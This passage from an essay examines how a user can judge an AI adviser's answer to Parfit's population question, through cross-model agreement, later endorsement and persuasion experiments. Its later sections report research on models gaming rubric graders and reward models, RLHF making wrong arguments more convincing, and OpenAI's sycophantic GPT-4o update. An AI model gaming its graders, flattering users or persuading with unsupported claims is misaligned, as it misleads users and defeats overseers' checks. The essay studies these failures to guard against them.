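The last condition is the hardest to meet. Parfit's argument has been in print since 1984, so every current model could have learned both the argument and the responses to it. A developer could train models only on text from before 1984 and see whether they still reached "yes", but those models could learn from what earlier philosophers wrote about total and average welfare. A user could more easily make up a new case, with unfamiliar populations and numbers, and ask the models which outcome is better and why. The models could still apply a theory they had read about, but they couldn't repeat a published verdict on that case.

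She should also avoid yes-or-no questions, because two advisers who are both wrong will always agree on them. If she asks what is wrong with a long argument, there are many possible wrong answers, and models that went wrong independently would probably give different ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* makes this point about open-ended reasoning, where the right answer can win the most votes even if most of the individual answers are wrong. But models often give the same wrong answer, which reduces this advantage. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

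### When the models disagree

Suppose seven of the ten models say "yes" and three say "no". The first step is to ask each model several more times, because some of the disagreement may be chance variation. These repeats shouldn't count as extra votes. In the Fermi estimates, two answers from the same model had an error correlation of 0.91, so ten answers from one model would count as about 1.1 independent answers.

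If the split persists, at least one group is wrong, and the majority's answer deserves less trust. In Kohli's study, the majority was right on 91% of the pairs when all nine models agreed and on 63% when any dissented. By the same calculation as before, a dissent had a likelihood ratio of about 0.67, which would lower a user's confidence in the majority's answer from 50% to 40%. This modest drop gives her no reason to side with the minority.

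The minority's arguments are worth reading because a majority vote can miss a correct answer that some of the models gave. On the questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The vote therefore missed an available correct answer on about 14% of the questions. With law, a reader can look up the statute to see which model was right, but a philosophical answer can't be checked that way.

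For the population question, she can ask each model whether it would give up the addition premise, the levelling premise, the quality claim or transitivity. The seven might all give up the quality claim, and the three the addition premise. If none has made a mistake in logic, the models differ only in their starting intuitions. The count of seven to three would then measure how common each intuition is among current models, which depends on their training data.

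## Asking people later whether the advice was right

Ten models that share an intuition may have learned it from the same texts, so the user may prefer to consult people, starting with herself. She could accept the adviser's "yes" provisionally, think about it for a year, read some critics of the total view, and then ask herself whether the advice was right. If she still thinks it was, how strongly her endorsement supports the advice depends partly on what makes an answer to the population question right.

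### Evidence of the right answer, or part of it

There may be a fact about whether a larger population with lower welfare can be better, regardless of what anyone thinks. If so, people's later endorsement of the advice is evidence about that fact, but they can be wrong, and many people can make the same mistake.

Alternatively, the right answer may be whatever people would accept after reflecting well, in which case there would be no further fact for them to miss. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, allows for this view. He wants AIs to do "human-like" philosophy, meaning the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. He avoids calling it "correct" because there may be no correct kind, at least in ethics. One of his examples is whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. Our existing moral practices may not settle this case, but we may still care a great deal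 that people extend them in our way, even if we can't say exactly what our way is.

The population question may be similar. We form most of our judgements about welfare in cases where the same people will exist whatever we do, and those judgements may not determine what to say about ten billion extra lives.

Even on the second view, the user's opinion after a year is only evidence of the right answer. That answer depends on what she would think if she knew the relevant arguments, made no mistakes and nobody manipulated her. She still has to ask how often people in her position endorse answers they would reject after better reflection.

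The two views do differ on whether other people's opinions are evidence about her answer. Carlsmith doubts that human values have a single privileged point of consensus, since people might extend the same concepts differently even after careful thought. If he is right, "yes" could be the right answer for the user and the wrong one for her brother, so her brother's disagreement needn't count against her answer. If one fact holds for everyone, her brother's disagreement is some evidence against her answer.

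Carlsmith also warns against relying on consensus. People can see how opinion in ethics changes and where a consensus forms, but the consensus may be wrong, and he writes that it feels "much less like 'ground truth'". This is a problem on both views, because a consensus can come from fashion or social pressure without much reflection, or from everyone taking the same advice.

### Advice that wins its own approval

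For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked the newly released ChatGPT several times in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers were for the sacrifice and some were against it. They kept three answers on each side and gave each participant one at random, along with a version of the trolley problem. Participants who read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than those who read one against it. In the version where someone has to push a stranger off a bridge, whether the majority approved depended on which side the advice took. Telling participants that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference.

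The researchers then asked whether participants would have judged the same way without the advice. 80% said they would, but only 67% thought other people would have. Yet the judgements that people said they would have made anyway still depended on which advice they had read. So when the user says a year later that she would have come round to "yes" on her own, she may be sincere but mistaken.

The study's analysis covers only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited, because the rest couldn't correctly identify both who had advised them and what the advice was. Every participant read some advice, so the results don't show how far the advice on each side moved people from their initial views. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found in two studies with 1,925 people in total that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as expert advice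 did. Some decisions were harder to influence, particularly those based on negative emotions.

Current models can hold persuasive conversations as well as write a paragraph of advice. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text for about 14 minutes without being told whether their partner was an AI or a human, and rate it again. The AIs moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters, although the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics, and had done about eight hours of paid research. After the debaters had practised against the AI, they were still 4.1 points behind. In another experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation to Save the Children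 by about 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

The AIs seem to have won by making more claims. They made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers held an AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups in the experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants also barely noticed inaccuracy. The share of a partner's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. An adviser that gives the user many points in favour of "yes" may therefore win her approval whether or not the points are good.

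Most of this influence wears off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants about the same policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. They hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, and roughly three in ten participants didn't answer it, but those problems alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

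That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn something by asking users later whether they still endorse the advice. But the user may consult her adviser every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect. Their participants also kept hearing about policies from newspapers, friends and politicians, while the user might hear about population ethics only from the adviser.

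Some beliefs may also stay changed for longer than others. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss the evidence with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. *Science* has since issued an expression of concern about the paper because of errors in the published dataset and in how the researchers screened participants. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes Costello as saying that none of the findings will change, and reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced them in two experiments. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and the reported effect is still about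 20%.

In that study the advice was mostly true, so advice that people still approved of later was usually right. In a later experiment, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that people were not inherently less susceptible to an AI that misled them than to one that informed them, though arguing against conspiracy theories produced more of the large changes in belief. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the effect on people's beliefs. Neither remedy would help much with the population question. An adviser can argue for "yes" or for "no" using only accurate statements, and nobody can correct the wrong answer without first knowing which answer is wrong.

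### A test with three groups

Each of these experiments lacks something that the user would need. Krügel and colleagues had advice on both sides but no group without advice and no later survey. Hackenburg and colleagues had a group without persuasion and a later survey, but the persuaders argued for only one side of each issue. A test of endorsement would combine the two designs:

1. Recruit people who haven't studied population ethics and assign them at random to three groups.
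2. Have the first group discuss the population question with an adviser that argues for "yes".
3. Have the second group discuss it with the same model, under the same instructions and time limit, arguing for "no".
4. Have the third group chat with the model about something unrelated.
5. Several months later, ask all three groups the population question in new words and with new numbers, without mentioning the earlier conversation.
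6. Only then ask the first two groups whether their adviser was right.

The fifth step comes before the sixth because reminding people of the adviser could revive its influence.

Suppose 70% of the first group endorse the "yes" adviser and 65% of the second group endorse the "no" adviser. If "yes" is right, people endorse the right adviser 70% of the time and the wrong one 65% of the time, so endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 70 ÷ 65, or 1.08. If "no" is right, the ratio is 65 ÷ 70, or 0.93. If the user starts at 50%, the first ratio would take her to 52% and the second to 48%, so it hardly matters that she doesn't know which is correct.

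Comparing the advised groups with the third group, which got no advice, shows how much of the endorsement the advisers produced. If 52% of the third group say "yes", the "yes" adviser raised that share by 18 points, to 70%, and the "no" adviser lowered it by 17 points, to 35%. About one in four people who endorse the "yes" adviser would then be doing so because of the conversation.

The results could also come out very differently. The figures in this table are invented, and a person counts as endorsing an adviser if they give the adviser's answer in the later survey.

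| What happened | Say "yes" after the "yes" adviser | Say "yes" without advice | Say "yes" after the "no" adviser | Ratio if "yes" is right | Ratio if "no" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both advisers still have a strong effect | 70% | 52% | 35% | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| The advice has mostly worn off | 82% | 80% | 78% | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| Only the "yes" adviser persuades | 70% | 50% | 48% | 1.35 | 0.74 |

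In the second row, people endorse one adviser far more often than the other, and for their own reasons. But the ratio is 3.7 or 0.27 depending on which answer is right, which is what the user wanted to find out. To count the result in favour of "yes", she needs a reason to think that people's own opinions tend to be right. She has at least a weak one if the right answer is whatever people would accept on reflection. If the answer is instead a fact that holds regardless of what people think, 80% of people may just share a mistaken intuition.

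So the test can more easily show that endorsement is nearly worthless, as in the first row, than that it is worth a lot. In the third row, the arguments for "yes" may be better, or the model may just be better at arguing for it.

Reliably telling 70% from 65% would take about 1,400 people in each group at the final survey. If three in ten dropped out, as in the British experiments, the researchers would have to recruit about 2,000 per group. An AI company or a government could afford that. A single user can't run the test herself, but she could use published results if somebody ran it on her question.

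### The argument from moral progress

A few months may be too short a wait, since moral opinion can take generations to settle. In the eighteenth century, slavery was legal in much of the world and abolitionists were a minority. Today nearly everyone thinks the abolitionists were right, including most descendants of slave owners. People also mostly approve of earlier generations' decisions to let women vote and enter the professions. If the changes that later generations approve of tend to be improvements, lasting approval is a sign that a moral answer is right. Shulman makes a short version of this argument when he remarks that we have liked how society adjusted its values.

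The main objection is that we judge the past by values that the changes gave us. Suppose that moral values drift at random, like a point on a line that moves one step left or right in each generation depending on a coin toss. Suppose also that people judge earlier generations by how far those generations' values were from their own. The generation just before is always one step away. The one 25 generations back is about four steps away on average, and the one 100 generations back is about eight. People would see morality getting steadily closer to the truth, although by assumption nothing was improving. They would see the same thing wherever their values had ended up, so we can't use their approval to distinguish progress from drift.

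We also tend to remember the changes that lasted. Many educated people in the early twentieth century thought compulsory sterilisation was moral progress. In 1907 Indiana passed a law requiring it for some people, and in 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld a similar Virginia law by eight votes to one. Someone who asked that year whether the reformers had been right would have found plenty of approval.

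The drift objection is weaker against abolition than against most changes, because the case for abolition didn't depend on values that came later. Enslaved people already hated slavery, and many risked their lives to escape it. Slave owners would not have accepted it for themselves or their own children. As McGrath accepted, the money in the slave trade was a reason to distrust its defenders' judgement. A fair-minded person in 1780 could have seen all this. But then the support for abolition comes from these reasons, and our approval today adds fairly little. We have no comparable reasons on the population question, so an argument from later approval would have to rest on that approval alone.

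### When later approval counts for more

Later approval is stronger evidence that advice was right when people are unlikely to approve of wrong advice. The most obvious way to make them less likely to do so is to show them the best objections before asking. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of people who get right advice later approve of it, and so do 70% of people who get wrong advice. Right advice is then 1.14 times as likely to be approved. If hearing the best objections cut those figures to 60% and 30%, right advice would be twice as likely to be approved, even though fewer people approved of it than before. In the three-group test, the researchers could show everyone the strongest case for the other side before the last survey. The user could do the same by reading the critics, provided she didn't let the adviser choose them.

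It also helps if people who never heard the advice reach the same answer. The test's third group gives a rough measure of this. These people will be harder to find as more of the public consults the same few models. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. Researchers who want to know what people think about population ethics without AI advice should probably record it soon.

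Approval from people who lost by a change is better evidence that the change was right than approval from people who gained, because the gainers have a reason to approve whether or not it was right. In the move from A to B, the first ten billion people each lose 25 points of welfare. If they later thought the move was right, their approval would be stronger evidence than approval from the other ten billion, who exist only because of the move and have good lives at 75.

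Population questions have a further problem because the choice affects who exists to be asked about it. If a society chooses B, half of the people it can later ask would not have existed under A. If it chooses A, everyone it can later ask has an even better life, and the people who would have existed only under B cannot be asked. Most people might well approve in either case, so the society would learn little from asking them whether it had chosen well.

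Finally, people should be free to reverse the decision. Someone who can't afford to leave a town may learn to like it, so her liking it is weaker evidence that the town is good than if she had turned down a chance to move. A society that can't undo a decision may likewise come to accept it. Its approval would be even weaker evidence if the decision had also silenced critics or changed what schools and AI models teach the next generation. Carlsmith thinks most philosophical mistakes are survivable, since people already make plenty of them, and he worries much more about mistakes that become permanent or go uncorrected for too long.

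### Waiting, and deciding without waiting

Delay alone meets none of these conditions. If a conversation's effect fades in ten months, the person largely returns to her earlier opinion, which may have been a prejudice. The user may also keep herself persuaded. If she has defended "yes" to her friends or given money because of it, she has a reason to go on believing it, and she may return to the same adviser whenever she has doubts.

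Philosophers have had more than forty years to study the objections to Parfit's argument and change their minds, and they are still divided. Another year of thought may change the user's mind about populations, but many people who have thought about it for longer will disagree with her, whatever she concludes.

She may also have to decide sooner than that, for example about a bequest or a vote. The easiest precaution is to write down her own answer and her reasons before she opens the conversation. Krügel's participants couldn't reliably work out afterwards what they would have thought without advice, and a written note would save her from guessing. If her answer changes, she can look for the argument that changed it and check whether she would have accepted it the day before.

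Researchers can also run the first half of the three-group test in an afternoon, by surveying everyone straight after the conversations. In the experiments on British policies, persuasion was strongest then. If the "yes" and "no" groups give similar answers even at that point, a single conversation probably isn't what makes people endorse the advice. If each group mostly agrees with its own adviser, the user should give little weight to her current agreement with hers. If she can choose an action that she could later undo, changing her mind next year will still be of some use to her.

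Another option is to ask an AI to predict what people will think after reflection. Researchers could score some of these predictions, such as forecasts of how people who receive no advice will answer a moral question six months from now. Accurate forecasts would show that the AI can predict ordinary changes of opinion, but they would be weaker evidence that it knows what people would think after reflecting much better than they ever actually do. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be able to work this out, and he is more concerned about whether they will be disposed to use that knowledge. Telling the user that she will come to agree with the adviser could also spoil the prediction, since hearing it may help persuade her.

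## What training an AI to pass the checks does to them

AI companies train their models to give answers that people like and automated graders score highly. They could also train an AI adviser to agree with itself, to write arguments that readers find convincing, or to do well on answerable questions. The adviser might then pass the user's checks only because its developers trained it to.

Suppose that before this training, 90% of advisers with the right answer pass a check and 30% of advisers with the wrong answer do. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a pass raises the user's confidence in the answer from 50% to 75%. Nobody can tell the trainers which answers about populations are right, so they reward advisers for passing whether their answers are right or wrong. If 99% of right advisers and 90% of wrong ones pass after the training, the ratio is 1.1, and a pass raises the user's confidence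 only from 50% to 52%.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives an example from Hanoi under French rule, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats, which could breed and supply more tails.

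Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. The Hanoi case is adversarial, because the rat catchers had aims of their own and exploited the measure. The other three can affect an adviser that has no aims at all:

- **Regressional:** anyone who picks the answers with the highest scores also picks answers whose scores are too high by luck.
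- **Extremal:** the very highest scores come from unusual answers, for which a high score may no longer go with high quality.
- **Causal:** someone acts on whatever produces the score and so breaks its link with quality.

To see the first effect, suppose a developer has a grader score 1,000 answers to the population question and shows the user the one with the highest score. Each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error. Quality and error both follow bell curves that average zero, with standard deviations (a measure of spread) of 1 for quality and 2 for error. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or √5. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, so the winning answer scores about 7.2. Quality accounts for one fifth of the variance in scores, so on average it accounts for one fifth of the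 winning score, or about 1.4.

That is still better than a random answer, whose expected quality is zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, and here the developer could correct for it by dividing the winner's score by five. But he would need to know how large the grader's errors are, which he can't measure without some answers whose quality he already knows.

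The problem gets worse if the checks sometimes make extreme errors. Suppose one answer in 100 contains a trick, such as a confident claim to have met every objection in the literature. The trick adds 20 points to the score but lowers the quality by 1 point, because the claim replaces an actual reply.

| Answers to choose from | Winner's score without the trick | Winner's quality without the trick | Winner's quality if 1% of answers use it |
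|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | −0.3 |

The trick rarely turns up among ten answers, so a developer who tried the method on a small scale would probably see nothing wrong. Among 1,000 answers, about ten use it, and one of those is chosen. The user then gets an answer that is worse, on average, than one chosen at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that how often extreme errors occur determines whether optimizing a measure too far is useless for the real goal or harms it.

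### From choosing answers to training on them

Selection picks from a model's answers without changing the model, while training changes the model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. In the example, the trick would go from appearing in 1% of answers to appearing in nearly all of them, and a user who asked the adviser a single question would probably get an answer that used it.

Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then use its predictions as the score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied when this goes wrong. Using human ratings would have required a huge number of them, so a second model, the "gold standard", supplied the ratings instead. The researchers optimized against the reward model both by picking the best of many answers and by reinforcement learning,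 which adjusts a model to make high-scoring answers more likely. With either method, optimizing too far lowered the gold-standard score, which they called overoptimization. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold-standard score rose at first and then declined as training took the model further from its starting point, and later research found the same pattern with a training method that uses no reward model.

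### Fitting the test and persuading the reader

A good forecasting record is evidence about an adviser's ethics only if the same good judgement helps with both. Manheim and Garrabrant describe students who take two tests whose scores are correlated. If their teacher trains general test-taking skills, scores may rise, but a good result on one test becomes a weaker sign of a good result on the other. Similarly, a developer who trains an adviser on thousands of forecasts may teach it how often incumbents win elections, which will raise its score but may not change its ethical judgement about populations at all. The same thing can happen to Shulman's epistemic rules if developers revise them after every wrong forecast, because the rules will come to fit the test questions.

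Legible reasoning has a different problem because training can make bad arguments more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in ordinary training on human preferences, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Paid readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. After training with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, readers approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the answers were barely more accurate. Readers' error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

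Before training, the model sometimes began an argument defending one answer and ended it defending the other, which was easy to spot. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and readers found its invented evidence more believable.

These figures are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually likely to produce this result. For example, the training passages had been cut so short that most of the questions couldn't be answered from them. They corrected the problems in one experiment, which used Chatbot Arena votes, and found no support for the original claim. In their LessWrong post, they say they don't question that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

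The bug matters here because a model that can't see the relevant part of a passage can't learn to be right, so it can raise its score only by being more persuasive. Training a model on population ethics always has this problem, because trainers can't reward right answers more than wrong ones, and correcting their code wouldn't change that. Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding models for correctness, and those models misled people far less often, but this method requires knowing the right answers.

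### Marking arguments with a checklist

When there is no answer key, developers often have an AI grade each answer against a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. This would be a natural way to automate the plan of Bentham's Bulldog to grade AIs on how well they argue.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small model that researchers trained on medical rubrics. The model's score on detailed criteria like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria written by doctors and withheld from training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became about four times as long, and one advised calling an ambulance only after more than 2,000 characters.

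The rubric gave points for each criterion separately, so the model could miss the one decision that mattered and make up the points with advice nobody had asked for. If an adviser on population ethics got a point for each objection it mentioned, it could likewise list eight minor ones and skip the quality claim, the objection most likely to change the user's mind. The researchers then grouped the criteria, so that a group counted only if the answer met all its criteria and avoided certain serious faults. This raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

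A better grader doesn't solve the problem either. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a fairly accurate grader, then had three leading AI models compare its answers with the untrained model's. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the grading rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should include, and only about 9% was for things it should get right or avoid. In philosophy as in medicine, it is easier to list what a good argument contains than every way it can go wrong.

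### Consistent mistakes and shared graders

Developers can train a model for consistency without knowing any right answers, by rewarding it for giving the same answer to different versions of a question. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on models they had trained to have particular faults. Consistency training reduced one fault, cheating on tasks to get a higher score, in 63% of runs. But it usually made models more sycophantic, reducing their tendency to confirm a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem in only 25% of runs.

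According to Africa and Mani, cheating took many different forms, so pressure to be consistent tended to remove it, while agreeing with the user was a stable habit that the same pressure reinforced. The study suggests that consistency training is least likely to remove a mistake that an AI adviser already makes consistently, such as a wrong intuition about populations that stays the same however the question is worded. It doesn't show that the training would make a commercial adviser more sycophantic, because the faults were artificial and sycophancy hardly changed in models that developers had already trained as assistants.

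Consistency training also doesn't determine which of two conflicting answers the model gives up. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training a model so that the rules it states match its behaviour. If the model says it refuses a certain kind of request but complies, it can earn the reward by starting to refuse or by relaxing the rule. Similarly, if the adviser says that adding people can never justify a loss to those who already exist, but also ranks B above A, training would reward it equally for dropping either claim. In the extreme case, the answers stop depending on the questions. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model answered ten-option questions by letter and earned a reward for agreeing with itself. It mostly settled on the same letter for different questions.

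Agreement between models can also become weaker evidence if companies train them with graders that make the same mistakes. The nearest evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who compared a weak grader with a strong one. The weak grader wrongly gave credit about seven times as often, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims the answer only implied, and accepted text that was merely on the right topic. Both graders came from OpenAI, so graders from different companies might have less in common. If those graders do share the same mistakes, ten companies could train ten models to exploit the same weaknesses. If that raised the average correlation between the models' errors from 0.4 to 0.6, their agreement would provide about as much evidence as agreement among 1.6 independent models,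 instead of 2.2.

### Training for approval

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

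OpenAI's tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery before launch, and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The trial measured users' approval, which is part of what the training had rewarded, so it was a poor test of whether the training had gone wrong. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Training instead on ratings that people give months later might well reduce flattery, but it would also train the model on the endorsement that the user hoped to treat as independent evidence.

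The GPT-4o problem became clear within days because people can recognise flattery when they see enough of it. If an update made the adviser a little more likely to answer "yes" about populations, nobody would have a reason to complain.

### Signs that remain without an answer key

In each of these cases, people could compare the trained score with something closer to what they wanted, such as correct answers, doctors' criteria or the public's reaction. A developer who trains an AI to advise on philosophy may see only that the score has gone up. No later result will show whether the advice got better too, but some warning signs don't require such a result.

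The clearest sign is a training score that keeps rising while scores on held-out checks, which were not used to train or select the model, stay flat. With their weaker grader, Mahmoud and colleagues saw the training score climb sharply while the score from their panel of stronger models levelled off. Early in training on medical questions, all three panel members rejected 39% of the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit. By the end, they rejected 65%. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a routine for catching this, in which the training grader and a stronger one from another model family both mark the same answers to new questions every 20 steps.

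For philosophy, the second marker could be a group of philosophers who had no part in the training. If the marks they give stay flat while the score used in training rises, the adviser is probably learning to give answers the grader likes. If their marks rise too, that is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because the philosophers may share the grader's tastes.

Developers should also check the individual parts of a rubric score. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some parts systematically fell while the total rose. The total can also stop distinguishing between answers. In one training run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight of the model's answers got full marks on 41% of the prompts. The model had gained credit on some answers by stating that they were correct.

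Another sign is a confident verdict that depends on the grader. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a test in which two AI judges compared science answers without a rubric. One preferred the untrained model about 90% of the time and the other about 1%. Either judge alone would have given a clear result, with no hint that it was in dispute. A developer could train two copies of the adviser with different graders and ask both the population question. If both are confident but one says "yes" and the other "no", the graders have probably determined the answers.

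The user can look for the last sign herself. She can tell the adviser in one conversation that she is an economist and in another that she is a priest, and ask for its best argument each time. Different examples are harmless, because good teachers also choose examples to suit their students. But if the argument for the economist assumes that only total welfare matters, and the one for the priest assumes that totals can't capture the worth of a life, the adviser chose at least one of those premises to suit its audience. She can present both premises in a third conversation and ask the adviser which one it accepts.

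### Safeguards and their costs

Developers can limit how hard they optimize. In the example with the trick, picking the best of ten answers was safer than picking the best of 1,000, but if there is no trick, the best of ten has half the expected quality of the best of 1,000. Stopping training early involves a similar tradeoff. On an outside medical test, the model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the weaker grader did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450, while the training grader's score did not indicate that training should stop. Developers can also penalize a model for moving away from its starting point, but in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a stronger penalty restored the lost quality only once the model had stopped learning.

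Rotating graders makes it harder for a model to learn one grader's weaknesses. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes related methods, including combining several reward models and leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step. All of these methods add work or expense, and they do little about weaknesses that the graders share. For moral questions, someone also has to choose the graders, and rotating them would be no safeguard if they all accepted the total view.

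If developers kept approval out of training, they could still use endorsement as a check, but they would lose useful information. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A company that ignored ratings might also lose users to one that didn't. A compromise would be to train on complaints about factual errors and instructions the AI didn't follow, but leave out ratings of answers to contested moral questions.

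The most direct safeguard is to keep some checks out of training. The drawback is that the model can't learn from them, and good philosophical test questions are already scarce. The user can make up her own, but if she posts them online, a company might collect them for training.

Reusing a held-out check makes a pass weaker evidence, even if nobody trains on the check. Suppose again that 90% of right advisers and 30% of wrong ones pass. If an adviser fails, the developer adjusts its training and runs the check again, making up to five attempts in all. Suppose also that the adjustments never change whether the answer is right and that the attempts are independent. A right adviser will almost certainly pass at least once, but a wrong one now has an 83% chance of doing so (1 − 0.7⁵). The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.2, so a pass raises the user's confidence that the answer is right from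 50% to only about 55%.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI reasonably began adding tests for flattery to its release process, which should stop some flattering models from reaching the public. But a company that keeps adjusting a model until it passes will eventually release one that passes, so a pass becomes weaker evidence about flattery that the test can't detect. Developers can slow this down by writing new questions for each version, or by having an outside organisation run the check once and publish the result. If they also publish how many earlier versions failed, users can adjust how much they trust a pass.

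## Combining the checks and deciding how far to act

Catching a wrong answer is often easier than confirming a right one. Magnus once got an answer from ChatGPT that traced the name of the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who knew nothing else about the thesis could see that two of the names were wrong. If the answer had named a Rudner and a Douglas, that reader would still have had little reason to believe the rest of it. Magnus concludes that readers can use plausibility to reject what a chatbot writes, but not to accept it.

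Most checks on the adviser's "yes" are similarly lopsided, so the user should start with quick ones that can expose a mistake and leave those that mainly add support until later.

| Check, in order | What a failure requires | What a pass permits |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which of A and B is better, then swap their order | Treat the "yes" as no answer and return to her earlier confidence | Continue to the next check |
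| Test whether the argument is valid and its premises can all be true | Drop the argument, though its conclusion may still be true | Judge the premises, with no rise in confidence yet |
| Compare A, A+ and B in pairs, in several wordings | Ask which ranking the adviser would give up, and ignore any that change with the wording | A small rise, such as from 50% to 54% |
| Show readers the model's best cases for "yes" and "no" | If readers rate them equally, ignore how convincing the case for "yes" felt | A small rise, if readers' preferences have matched the truth on answerable questions |
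| Ask models from other companies | Trust the majority less and read the minority's arguments | A rise worth about two independent opinions, even from ten models |
| Look up the adviser's record on answerable questions | Find a better adviser | A rise that depends on how likely the skill is to carry over to ethics |
| Read the critics and reconsider months later | Reopen the question and undo what she can | Very little, unless people who never heard the advice agree |

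The swap takes two short conversations, and if the adviser fails it, she doesn't need to run the other checks on that answer. She should decide what counts as a failure before she starts. If she keeps rewording a question until the adviser passes, the pass becomes weaker evidence, as does a pass on a held-out check that a developer reruns after every adjustment.

### One cause behind several passes

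Suppose the adviser passes four checks, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the passes are independent, they multiply the user's odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5.1, and raise her probability from 50% to about 84%.

Suppose instead that one trait decides all four results: fluent text that stays close to human opinion. Such text tends to be consistent, readers find it convincing, other models trained on similar writing agree with it, and the user is likely to approve of it later. Suppose also that 90% of advisers with the right answer write this way, along with 60% of those with the wrong one, and that these advisers pass every check while the rest fail every check. An adviser with the right answer is still 1.5 times as likely to pass any single check as one with the wrong answer (90 ÷ 60). But an adviser that has passed one check is certain to pass the other three, whether or not it is right,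 so those three add no evidence. A user who started at 50% confidence reaches 60% after the first check and stays there.

Real checks probably fall somewhere between these cases. If the first pass has a ratio of 1.5 and each later one multiplies it by only 1.1, the combined ratio is about 2, which takes her to 67%. For each new check, she should ask how often a wrong adviser *that had passed the earlier checks* would also pass this one.

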